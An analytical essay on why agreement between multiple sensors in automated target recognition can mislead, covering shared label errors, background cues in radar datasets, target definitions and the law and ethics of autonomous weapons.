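Training labels for ships often come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio broadcast in which each ship reports its identity and position. Vinge, Belenguer-Plomer and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations*, matched AIS records to radar satellite images of twelve US ports. For each ship, they took the record closest in time to the image, up to 20 minutes away, and moved the reported position to the nearest strong radar echo within 500 metres. A ship sailing at 10 knots covers 500 metres in under two minutes, so an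 older record could attach one ship's label to another. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) describes a similar method, in which software assigns AIS messages to candidate ships by distance and time difference.

Vinge and colleagues note that crews can switch AIS off or falsify it, and that some vessels don't have to use it. If a type of patrol boat regularly broadcasts as a fishing vessel, a radar classifier trained on AIS labels can learn to classify that type as a fishing vessel. The radar will then agree with a signals sensor that picks up the same false broadcast, and both will be wrong.

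### A wrong label on an example

Shared labels can be misleading because annotators assigned the wrong class to an example, the list of classes lacks the right one, or the definition of a target is wrong.

The effect of wrong labels is easy to calculate. Suppose there are only two classes, and annotators have assigned the wrong one to 3% of objects. Suppose also that two sensors each depart from the label 5% of the time, independently of each other and of whether the label is right. There are two ways for both to be wrong about the true class. Both can follow a wrong label, or both can depart from a right one:

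0.03 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.95%

Multiplying the two 5% rates gives only 0.25%, about a twelfth of that. The table extends the calculation to three sensors.

| | One sensor | Two sensors | Three sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All depart from the label | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
| All wrong about the true class | 7.7% | 2.95% | 2.58% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 7.7% | 3.3% | 3.0% |

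The second row falls slowly because a larger group of sensors is less likely to agree on any answer. The last row shows how far agreement can be trusted, and it never falls below 3%, however many sensors the developers add.

A test set labelled in the same way gives the results in the first row. Nearly all the joint errors occur when both sensors reproduce a wrong label, so the test counts them as correct. Testing the sensors on paired images doesn't reveal these errors if both images have the wrong label.

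The effect on misidentification can be larger, because real targets are rare. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 100,000 objects are launchers. Suppose annotators have always labelled one kind of crane lorry as a launcher, and these lorries make up 1% of the non-targets. Each sensor flags 90% of launchers, 90% of crane lorries and 5% of other non-targets, with independent errors within each group. Both sensors then flag 810 launchers, about 802 crane lorries and about 245 other objects. A double detection is right 44% of the time, but a test using the same labels would give 87%. If a third sensor of the same quality must also flag the object, the test figure rises to 99% but the true figure only to 50%.

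### Random and consistent mistakes

These calculations assume that the classifiers learn the annotators' mistakes, which is most likely if the mistakes are consistent. If annotators mislabel 3% of images at random, most crane lorries in the training data still have the right label, and the classifier will usually learn the right class. The true and measured error rates above are then reversed. Two sensors that are each wrong about the true class 5% of the time are both wrong in 0.25% of cases, but the test measures 2.95% because it counts them as wrong whenever they contradict a bad label.

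A tester who finds many cases in which both sensors contradict the label should check the labels before concluding that the sensors are wrong. Finding few such cases doesn't show that the labels are right, because sensors that have learned a consistent labeling mistake will agree with it.

The 3% figure is invented, but consistent mistakes are plausible in radar data. Zhou and colleagues' survey of SAR recognition lists weak echoes, partly hidden objects and similar-looking classes among the causes of labelling errors. An object may return a weak echo in image after image, and annotators may misread it each time.

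AIS labels can contain both kinds of mistake. Vinge and colleagues acknowledge that ships not broadcasting AIS are labelled "no vessel". A cargo ship that has switched off its transmitter still looks like a cargo ship, so a detector will probably flag it, and the detection will count as a false alarm in testing. But if a type of small boat never carries AIS, all its examples are labelled "no vessel", and a detector can learn to ignore it. An optical detector trained on the same labels could learn to ignore it too.

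For a smaller dataset, Vinge and colleagues inspected about 2,500 image crops by hand and kept 2,010. They compared each ship's reported length with its length in the image and consulted public ship records. These checks should catch many wrong matches, but they won't find boats that never broadcast, because each crop was chosen around an AIS record.

Developers could instead have separate teams label the data for each sensor. If each team's labels are wrong for 3% of objects, independently of the other's, both sensors are wrong together in about 0.6% of cases instead of 2.95%. Even if working without photographs doubled both teams' error rates to 6%, the joint rate would be only about 1.1%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some objects would confuse both teams. Separate labeling would also be expensive. Annotating ATRNet-STAR, a recent radar dataset, took 14 annotators and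 two inspectors about four months.

### Classes missing from the list

A standard classifier divides a total probability of 100% among the classes it was trained on, and it has no output for an object that belongs to none of them. MSTAR, a set of US radar images from the 1990s, is the best-known dataset for radar target recognition, and its standard test has ten classes of military vehicle. A standard classifier trained only on these classes would have to assign a combine harvester to one of them.

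If a camera classifier has the same list, both sensors will identify every harvester as military. Their agreement is then no evidence that an object is military, because they would both call any object military. They might disagree about which military vehicle it is, which would be a useful warning, but fusion software that reports only "military" discards that disagreement.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested a milder form of the problem with 40 civilian vehicle types from ATRNet-STAR. Thirty types had training images at two radar viewing angles, and the other ten had them at only the first. Shaya then tested the network at the second angle, and repeated the experiment with different groups of ten until every type had been limited to one angle.

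| Gap between angles | Accuracy if no type has training images at the test angle | Accuracy for the ten if the other 30 have them | Images of the ten identified as one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Guessing at random would assign 75% of the images to one of the 30 familiar types, so at the widest gap the network favoured those types. Shaya suggests that it had learned to treat the appearance of that angle as a sign of them. It identified the 30 types correctly 69% of the time at the same angle, so an operator might think it was working reasonably well.

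All 40 types in this experiment were on the list, so the network could in principle have given the right answer, which it can't do for a type that is missing from the list. Shaya recommends sending an image to an analyst if its viewing angle is far from those of the training images for a candidate class. This check is easy because the angle is known, but it won't catch an unlisted type, such as a harvester, viewed from a familiar angle.

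Developers can add an "other" class, as in ATRNet-STAR, where it covers vehicles that happened to be in the scene. The class helps with vehicles similar to its examples, but a new vehicle may still look more like a launcher than like any of those examples. A fairer test uses vehicles kept out of training. *Wide angle SAR data for target discrimination research* describes a dataset with seven "confuser" vehicles that could serve this purpose. For a pair of sensors, developers would have to keep the same vehicles out of both training sets.

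### Background cues in radar datasets

A classifier can also learn the wrong feature from correct labels. If most of the launchers in its training set stand on gravel, it can learn to recognise the gravel instead of the launchers.

MSTAR is the classic example. Shaya reports that Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well partly because the training and test images had the same ground around the vehicles. Later researchers trained a network on the background alone and still got more than 40% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

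In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much eight networks relied on the background. They replaced the vehicle, its shadow and the background with noise in different combinations and recorded how the score for the correct class changed. The background accounted for 27–50% of the total effect. In the network that relied most on the background, the vehicle accounted for only 27%.

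Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to brightness. The contrast between a vehicle and its surroundings varied by class, with the same pattern in the training and test images. Grass height and moisture could cause such differences even in fields that look alike. When the researchers randomised the contrast, the networks relied less on the background, but the larger ones still used its texture.

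In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a dataset partly to overcome these limits. They placed 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, including a city, a factory and woodland. They trained ten networks on the two simplest scenes and tested them on the other three. Accuracy was only 12.9–33.6%, and the researchers suspected the backgrounds were the cause.

Shaya tested this suspicion by training and testing networks on whole images, on images with the vehicle blanked out, and on images with everything else blanked out.

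| Dataset and test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

Removing the background improved the network's accuracy in new scenes, so the background was causing some of its errors. But this recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy, so other differences between the scenes must matter too.

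Liu and colleagues assigned images to the training and test sets at random, so both sets can contain nearly identical views of one vehicle on the same patch of ground. This may partly explain the same-scene result. ATRNet-STAR made the problem easier to measure by allowing tests in new scenes, but it did not remove the problem from the standard test.

Training on more radar data didn't solve the problem either. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 SAR images. With the vehicle removed, it did 4 to 6 percentage points better than the original network, but it did no better in new scenes. These results come from one preprint comparing two networks, each trained in one way, so the size of the difference may not hold for other networks.

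### Whether paired images share these cues

Shaya's experiments used only radar images, so they don't show whether a network trained on photographs would learn the same backgrounds. Paired datasets make this possible. In UNICORN, both images in a pair cover roughly the same ground, and an aircraft collected every pair over Dayton, Ohio. If most of the buses there stood at one depot, its concrete would appear in both images of most bus pairs. Smooth concrete often looks pale in a photograph and dark in a SAR image, so the two networks would learn different patterns from the same depot, but both might then mistake a lorry parked on similar concrete for a bus.

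Backgrounds can also influence the labels directly. An oil tank is round, with no obvious orientation, but M4-SAR requires an angle for every object. Wang and colleagues report that the labelled angles of oil tanks depend on what surrounds them. The SAR detector is then trained to reproduce angles that someone chose based on the surroundings in a photograph.

Developers could check for shared cues by blanking out the vehicle in both images and counting how often the two classifiers still give the same class. If each classifier were right on 63.3% of images without vehicles, as Shaya's radar network was, both would be right on at least 26.6% of the pairs, because the two rates add up to 126.6%. Two classifiers guessing at random among 40 classes would both be right on only about 0.06%. Any such agreement would come entirely from the background.

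### A wrong definition of "target"

Class lists reflect decisions about what matters, so they treat pickup trucks differently. UNICORN gives pickups their own class, while ATRNet-STAR counts them as trucks. For some of their results, Hirsch and colleagues merged pickups with sedans, SUVs and vans into "light vehicles" because all four look similar on radar. Each choice suits its purpose, but none defines a military target.

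Suppose fighters in a district mount machine guns on pickups, and planners respond by defining every pickup as a target. Of 1,000 pickups, 20 carry guns. If two sensors each recognise 90% of pickups independently, both will flag the same 810, of which about 16 are armed. Even if the sensors never mistake another vehicle for a pickup, 98% of the vehicles they both flag will be unarmed.

Checking the labels won't reveal this error, because every label follows the definition. Adding a class won't help either, since pickups are already on the list. Someone has to change the definition, for instance to "pickup with a mounted gun", and relabel the examples.

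The new definition may depend on a feature that only one sensor can detect. With their best method, Hirsch and colleagues' radar classifier was correct 33.3% of the time across ten classes and 52.2% after they merged the light vehicles. A radar that often confuses a pickup with a sedan is unlikely to show whether the pickup carries a gun. A camera might, but the radar would then provide no independent confirmation.

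### When status has no signature

Some definitions depend on facts that don't change an object's signature, which is what a sensor can measure, such as shape, heat, echoes and transmissions. An object's status, for example, depends on who controls it, how they are using it and whether the law protects it.

A farmer may drive the same model of pickup that fighters use to carry ammunition under a cover. A camera, a thermal imager and a radar may all identify the model correctly. If 2% of the pickups of that model in the area belong to fighters, the chance that this one belongs to them is still 2% after three correct identifications.

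When an army puts captured enemy vehicles into service, its own sensors can all misidentify them as hostile. Suppose the army has captured 10 of the 100 enemy launchers in an area and now uses them. The camera, thermal imager and SAR still recognise the type, and the signals sensor still matches the search radar. If all four classifiers were trained to label that type as hostile, they will agree that all 100 launchers are hostile and be wrong about the 10 captured ones. The training labels were correct before the capture, and the vehicles' signatures haven't changed since.

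The law of armed conflict protects a fighter who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, even though the same person with the same rifle may have been a lawful target a moment earlier. A camera could record a white flag, but a thermal imager may show only a piece of cloth at air temperature, and a radar may not detect it at all. In that case, software that requires two sensors to agree before it recognises a surrender will discard the only sign that the person is protected.

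### What behaviour, location and emissions can add

Still, status often leaves traces. Fighters may drive at different times from farmers, visit different places and use different radios. A captured launcher may carry a friendly IFF transponder, and a surrendering fighter may drop the rifle and raise both hands.

Such evidence can be strong. Suppose again that 2% of the pickups belong to fighters, and that in a given week 60% of these visit a certain ammunition depot, compared with 1% of the civilian pickups. A visit then raises the chance that a pickup belongs to fighters from 2% to about 55%.

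A second sensor wouldn't raise that figure much. If a camera and a radar both track the pickup to the depot, an analyst can be surer that it went there, but about 45% of the pickups that go there are civilian. The evidence can also become outdated. If an aid organisation starts handing out food next to the depot and 10% of civilian pickups begin to visit, the chance that a visiting pickup belongs to fighters falls to about 11%, even though the sensors record the same kind of visit as before.

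Analysts also need to know whether a classifier has already used the location. Shaya mentions parallel work on ships in which location and size explain much of what image models learn. If a classifier has learned to associate depots with fighters, an analyst who adds the depot visit as separate evidence counts the visit twice.

Developers could train classifiers directly on behaviour, but they would need examples of people whose status as fighters or civilians they know from another source. After an attack, the main record of a victim's status may be the attacker's own classification. If developers use that record as a label, a civilian attacked by mistake becomes a training example of a fighter, and developers can attach the same wrong label to the images from every sensor that observed the attack.

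## What agreement between sensors can justify

Sensors can correctly agree that a vehicle is a launcher without showing whether anyone may attack it, as with the captured launchers that had changed sides. Much of the moral debate about autonomous weapons is about how much this limitation matters. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention after activation. They strike when sensor data match a general target profile, such as the shape, speed and radar or infrared signature of a type of vehicle. Adding a second sensor makes an accidental match less likely.

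### The case for machines that sense more

The roboticist Ronald Arkin compares autonomous weapons with real soldiers rather than with a perfect observer. A machine can carry sensors that no soldier has and combine their data faster than a person can. In notes published by The World (2013), he describes the goal as causing fewer noncombatant casualties than human soldiers do. Heller (2023) supports the comparison with psychological research on how bias, emotion and physical limits distort people's decisions, particularly in combat. Heller thinks it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with the law of war better than soldiers do.

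The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for UN talks in Geneva, bases its case on existing weapons and software. Commanders sometimes mistake civilians for combatants in good faith, and they may have hours of video to examine. Software that searches the video could make them more aware of civilians nearby. The paper also describes a guided bomb, then in development, that uses millimetre-wave radar and an infrared imager to find and identify targets. The bomb weighs about 200 pounds, and its small warhead lowers the risk to people nearby.

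Some of the paper's evidence is about hitting a chosen target rather than identifying one. Its best-known example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, a known target that survived hundreds of US sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Greater precision also makes a weapon more likely to hit a lorry that its sensors have misidentified as a launcher. The paper gives no misidentification rate for the bomb's two sensors, which approach the target together and view it from nearly the same angle.

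The US position has changed little. According to Vesti's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци* (2026), which relays a Newsweek report, a US paper of 4 November 2026 argues that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can reduce risks to civilians compared with weapons without them. Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, emphasises teams of soldiers and machines, which he thinks could independently monitor the conduct of all sides.

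### What critics say sensors leave out

Sharkey (2012) argues in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that machines lack three things needed to distinguish civilians from combatants: adequate sensing, a definition of "civilian" that a programmer can turn into code, and common sense about what is happening on a battlefield. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. The Harpy checks the radar's signal against a database but can't detect whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or a school roof.

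A second sensor would partly solve the Harpy's problem. A camera might show the school, but it might not show whether children were inside or soldiers had taken over the building. Sharkey's claim that sensors can identify a human but not much else is out of date, since classifiers now recognise many kinds of vehicle and weapon. But his point about definitions doesn't depend on how good the sensors are.

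The ICRC makes a similar argument based on the law. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a civilian vehicle requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is one only while used that way. A target profile for an enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship, whereas one for utility trucks used by soldiers could easily match trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The difficulty is greater still for people, because a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it may produce similar sensor data.

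The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and limits the rest to objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians. It also argues that an attacker can't meet the duty to take all feasible precautions through a weapon's technical features alone. On that view, requiring two sensors to agree could be one precaution, but a commander would still have to do everything feasible to verify the target.

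*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and overlook how militaries are developing and deploying them. The two sides disagree least about objects such as warships and incoming missiles, whose signature usually indicates their status. Sari (2026) notes that militaries have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against such objects, but expects systems that process several data streams to widen the range of targets. Confidence in multiple sensors could then lead militaries to rely on agreement between them where it is much weaker evidence of status.

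*Robots and respect* raises another objection, that letting a machine select people as targets fails to show respect for the enemy's humanity. If that is right, agreement between sensors can't answer the objection, even if the sensors are never wrong.

In November 2026, governments agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC called this a missed opportunity. In a text from September, an expert group wrote that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with the law of war. But negotiators removed references to predictability and reliability, according to Human Rights Watch, cited in Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*. Requirements for predictability and reliability could have given states a reason to measure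 how often a weapon's sensors are wrong together.

### Two identifications before a long-range shot

Fighter pilots can fire missiles at aircraft too far away to recognise by eye. The rules for such shots vary between operations and are often secret. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition commanders generally required both an IFF interrogation and a second kind of electronic identification that gave positive evidence of an enemy, such as the pattern that an engine's spinning blades leave in radar echoes. A controller in an AWACS aircraft could also supply evidence, for instance by reporting that the contact had taken off from an enemy airfield.

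This rule combines a check for friends with a check for enemies. It relies on the assumption that whatever stops a friendly aircraft from replying doesn't also make it look hostile. That is plausible for a broken transponder, which doesn't affect the engine blades. Suppose 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply and the radar mistakes 1% of friendly aircraft for an enemy type. If the two errors are independent, both checks will fail for one friendly aircraft in 5,000.

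The calculation doesn't work when both sides fly the same aircraft. France and Iraq both had Mirage F1 fighters in 1991, and commanders kept the French ones out of the first days of the air war to avoid confusion. A radar that correctly identified a French Mirage would have reported an enemy type, so only the transponder would have protected the pilot. If the transponder had the same 2% failure rate, both checks would fail for one French Mirage in 50.

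The second identification also loses its value if it depends on the first. If a pilot calls a contact hostile because it hasn't replied to IFF, a controller who does so for the same reason adds no new evidence.

### Two kinds of sensor for nuclear warning

The United States looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor before it treats a missile warning as a real attack, a practice called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars detect the missiles later, when they rise above the horizon. The sensors differ in what they measure, where they are and which part of the flight they observe.

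The practice assumes that the two kinds of sensor have different causes of false alarms, and past incidents support this. In 1960 a US radar in Greenland mistook echoes from the rising moon for missiles, but the moon doesn't produce the exhaust flame that satellites detect. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported five US missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds, but sunlit clouds don't return radar echoes like a warhead's.

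The equipment that combines the reports must not introduce a common error either. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise reached the live warning system, and screens at several US command posts showed a large Soviet attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly and learned that the sensors had detected no attack. Comparing the screens with each other would not have revealed the error, because they all showed the same attack.

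Even genuine agreement would show only that a missile was in flight. In 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and briefly took it for a possible attack. An infrared satellite could have confirmed the launch without showing that the rocket carried scientific instruments.

Waiting for radar confirmation also uses up a substantial part of an intercontinental missile's flight, which lasts about half an hour. The wait makes sense because acting on a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Both this practice and the air-combat rule require the sensors to agree before anyone fires and leave the decision to a person, whereas an autonomous weapon would fire on the sensors' agreement alone.

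### The objection from confident errors

In the earlier worked example, adding a second sensor with an error correlation of 0.3 reduced false identifications from 50 to 17 per 1,000 non-targets. A weapon that attacked everything identified as a target would therefore wrongly attack 33 fewer objects per 1,000 non-targets. But both sensors would misidentify the object in each of the remaining 17 cases, so an operator would have less reason to question the result, and every weapon of the same design might repeat the error.

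Supporters of the second sensor can reply that the total number of false identifications matters most. A family in a misidentified lorry is no better off if only one sensor made the error. Rejecting the second sensor because the remaining errors are harder to question means accepting 33 more false identifications per 1,000 non-targets.

Requiring a second sensor to agree with the first can't increase wrongful attacks if the weapon examines the same objects, uses the same thresholds and has the same human oversight. However often an error recurs, the first sensor alone would have flagged anything that both sensors falsely flag.

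However, adding a second sensor may change human oversight. Suppose operators know that a single sensor is unreliable and stop 80% of the attacks that would follow from its errors. That leaves 10 wrongful attacks per 1,000 non-targets. If they stop only 20% of the attacks that would follow from errors on which both sensors agree, about 14 remain, so the second sensor has made the outcome worse. If operators never questioned agreement, the single sensor would be safer whenever they caught more than 66% of its errors.

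Commanders may also use the weapon more. If its error rate falls from 50 to 17 per 1,000 non-targets but it examines three times as many non-targets, it will produce slightly more false identifications in total. The wider range of targets that Sari expects could lead to such an increase in use.

### When recurrence reverses the comparison

Recurring errors matter most when the alternative is many human crews who make different mistakes. Suppose both sensors always flag crane lorries as launchers, and crane lorries make up 1.55% of non-targets. Each sensor also flags 3.5% of other non-targets, independently of the other. These rates match the example, in which each sensor alone falsely identifies about 50 of every 1,000 non-targets and both sensors falsely identify the same 17. Suppose human crews also make 50 errors per 1,000 but find no vehicle type especially hard.

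If the weapons move to a port where 10% of non-targets are crane lorries, the two sensors will agree in falsely flagging about 101 of every 1,000 non-targets, while the crews will still misidentify 50. The sensors make more false identifications than the crews once crane lorries exceed about 5% of non-targets, roughly three times their original share. An opponent could cause this by moving more crane lorries into the area.

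Recurrence can also help, because one software update can correct every weapon at once. If an update eliminated the crane-lorry error, the two sensors would falsely flag only about one non-target per 1,000, far fewer than the crews. But if the fault had gone unnoticed at the port for 100 days, it would take about another 100 days at the lower rate to make up for the extra errors. Agreement between the sensors could delay discovery of the fault, especially if the military's only record of the victims came from the weapon's own classifications.

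The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) cites a Pentagon directive that aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Average error rates describe only the probability. If a separate crew assessed each of ten crane lorries in an aid convoy, with a 5% chance of misidentifying it, all ten would probably survive, but a weapon with a fault that recurs with each lorry could attack them all.

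Using more weapons doesn't necessarily provide more confirmation of a target. A Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that swarms could share sensor information to help verify targets. Different viewing angles might expose a mistake, but ten drones with the same classifier could all misidentify the same crane lorry.

### What a human observer adds

An operator who sees only the message "launcher, both sensors agree" has no separate evidence about the vehicle. If the operator approves every such message, the approval does not change the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. An operator who can examine the original images may notice a crane's hook that both classifiers missed, but is still limited to what those images show.

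A person with other information can add much more. In 1983 the Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the satellite warning false partly because he expected a real US attack to involve far more than five missiles, an expectation that didn't come from the satellites. Captain Carlson's judgement about Iran Air Flight 655 was also partly separate from the *Vincennes* crew's, but it couldn't help them because he didn't pass it on.

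In the worked example, an object that both sensors flag has a 34% chance of being a target. Suppose that, of these objects, a ground observer who doesn't know the sensors' result confirms 90% of the targets and 10% of the non-targets. The observer's confirmation raises the chance to about 82%. If the observer hears the result first and wrongly confirms 60% of the non-targets, the chance rises only to about 43%.

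Human crews need the same scrutiny. Soldiers who rely on one another's reports can repeat the same mistake, as happened on the *Vincennes*. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* warns against treating reliability as one simple measure. A fair comparison would test crews and weapons on the same objects in the same conditions and count how often several crews make the same error.

The commander of an autonomous weapon makes the legal judgement before activating it. The ICRC says this judgement must cover every strike that could follow and account for reasonably foreseeable changes in the area. The commander's knowledge of the area can matter more than a second sensor. In the example, 1 object in 100 is a target, and a single detection is right 15% of the time. If the commander instead chooses an area where half the objects are targets, a single detection is right about 95% of the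 time and a double detection about 98%. If civilians then drive into the area until only 1 object in 100 is a target, a double detection is again right only 34% of the time, even though the sensors work as before.
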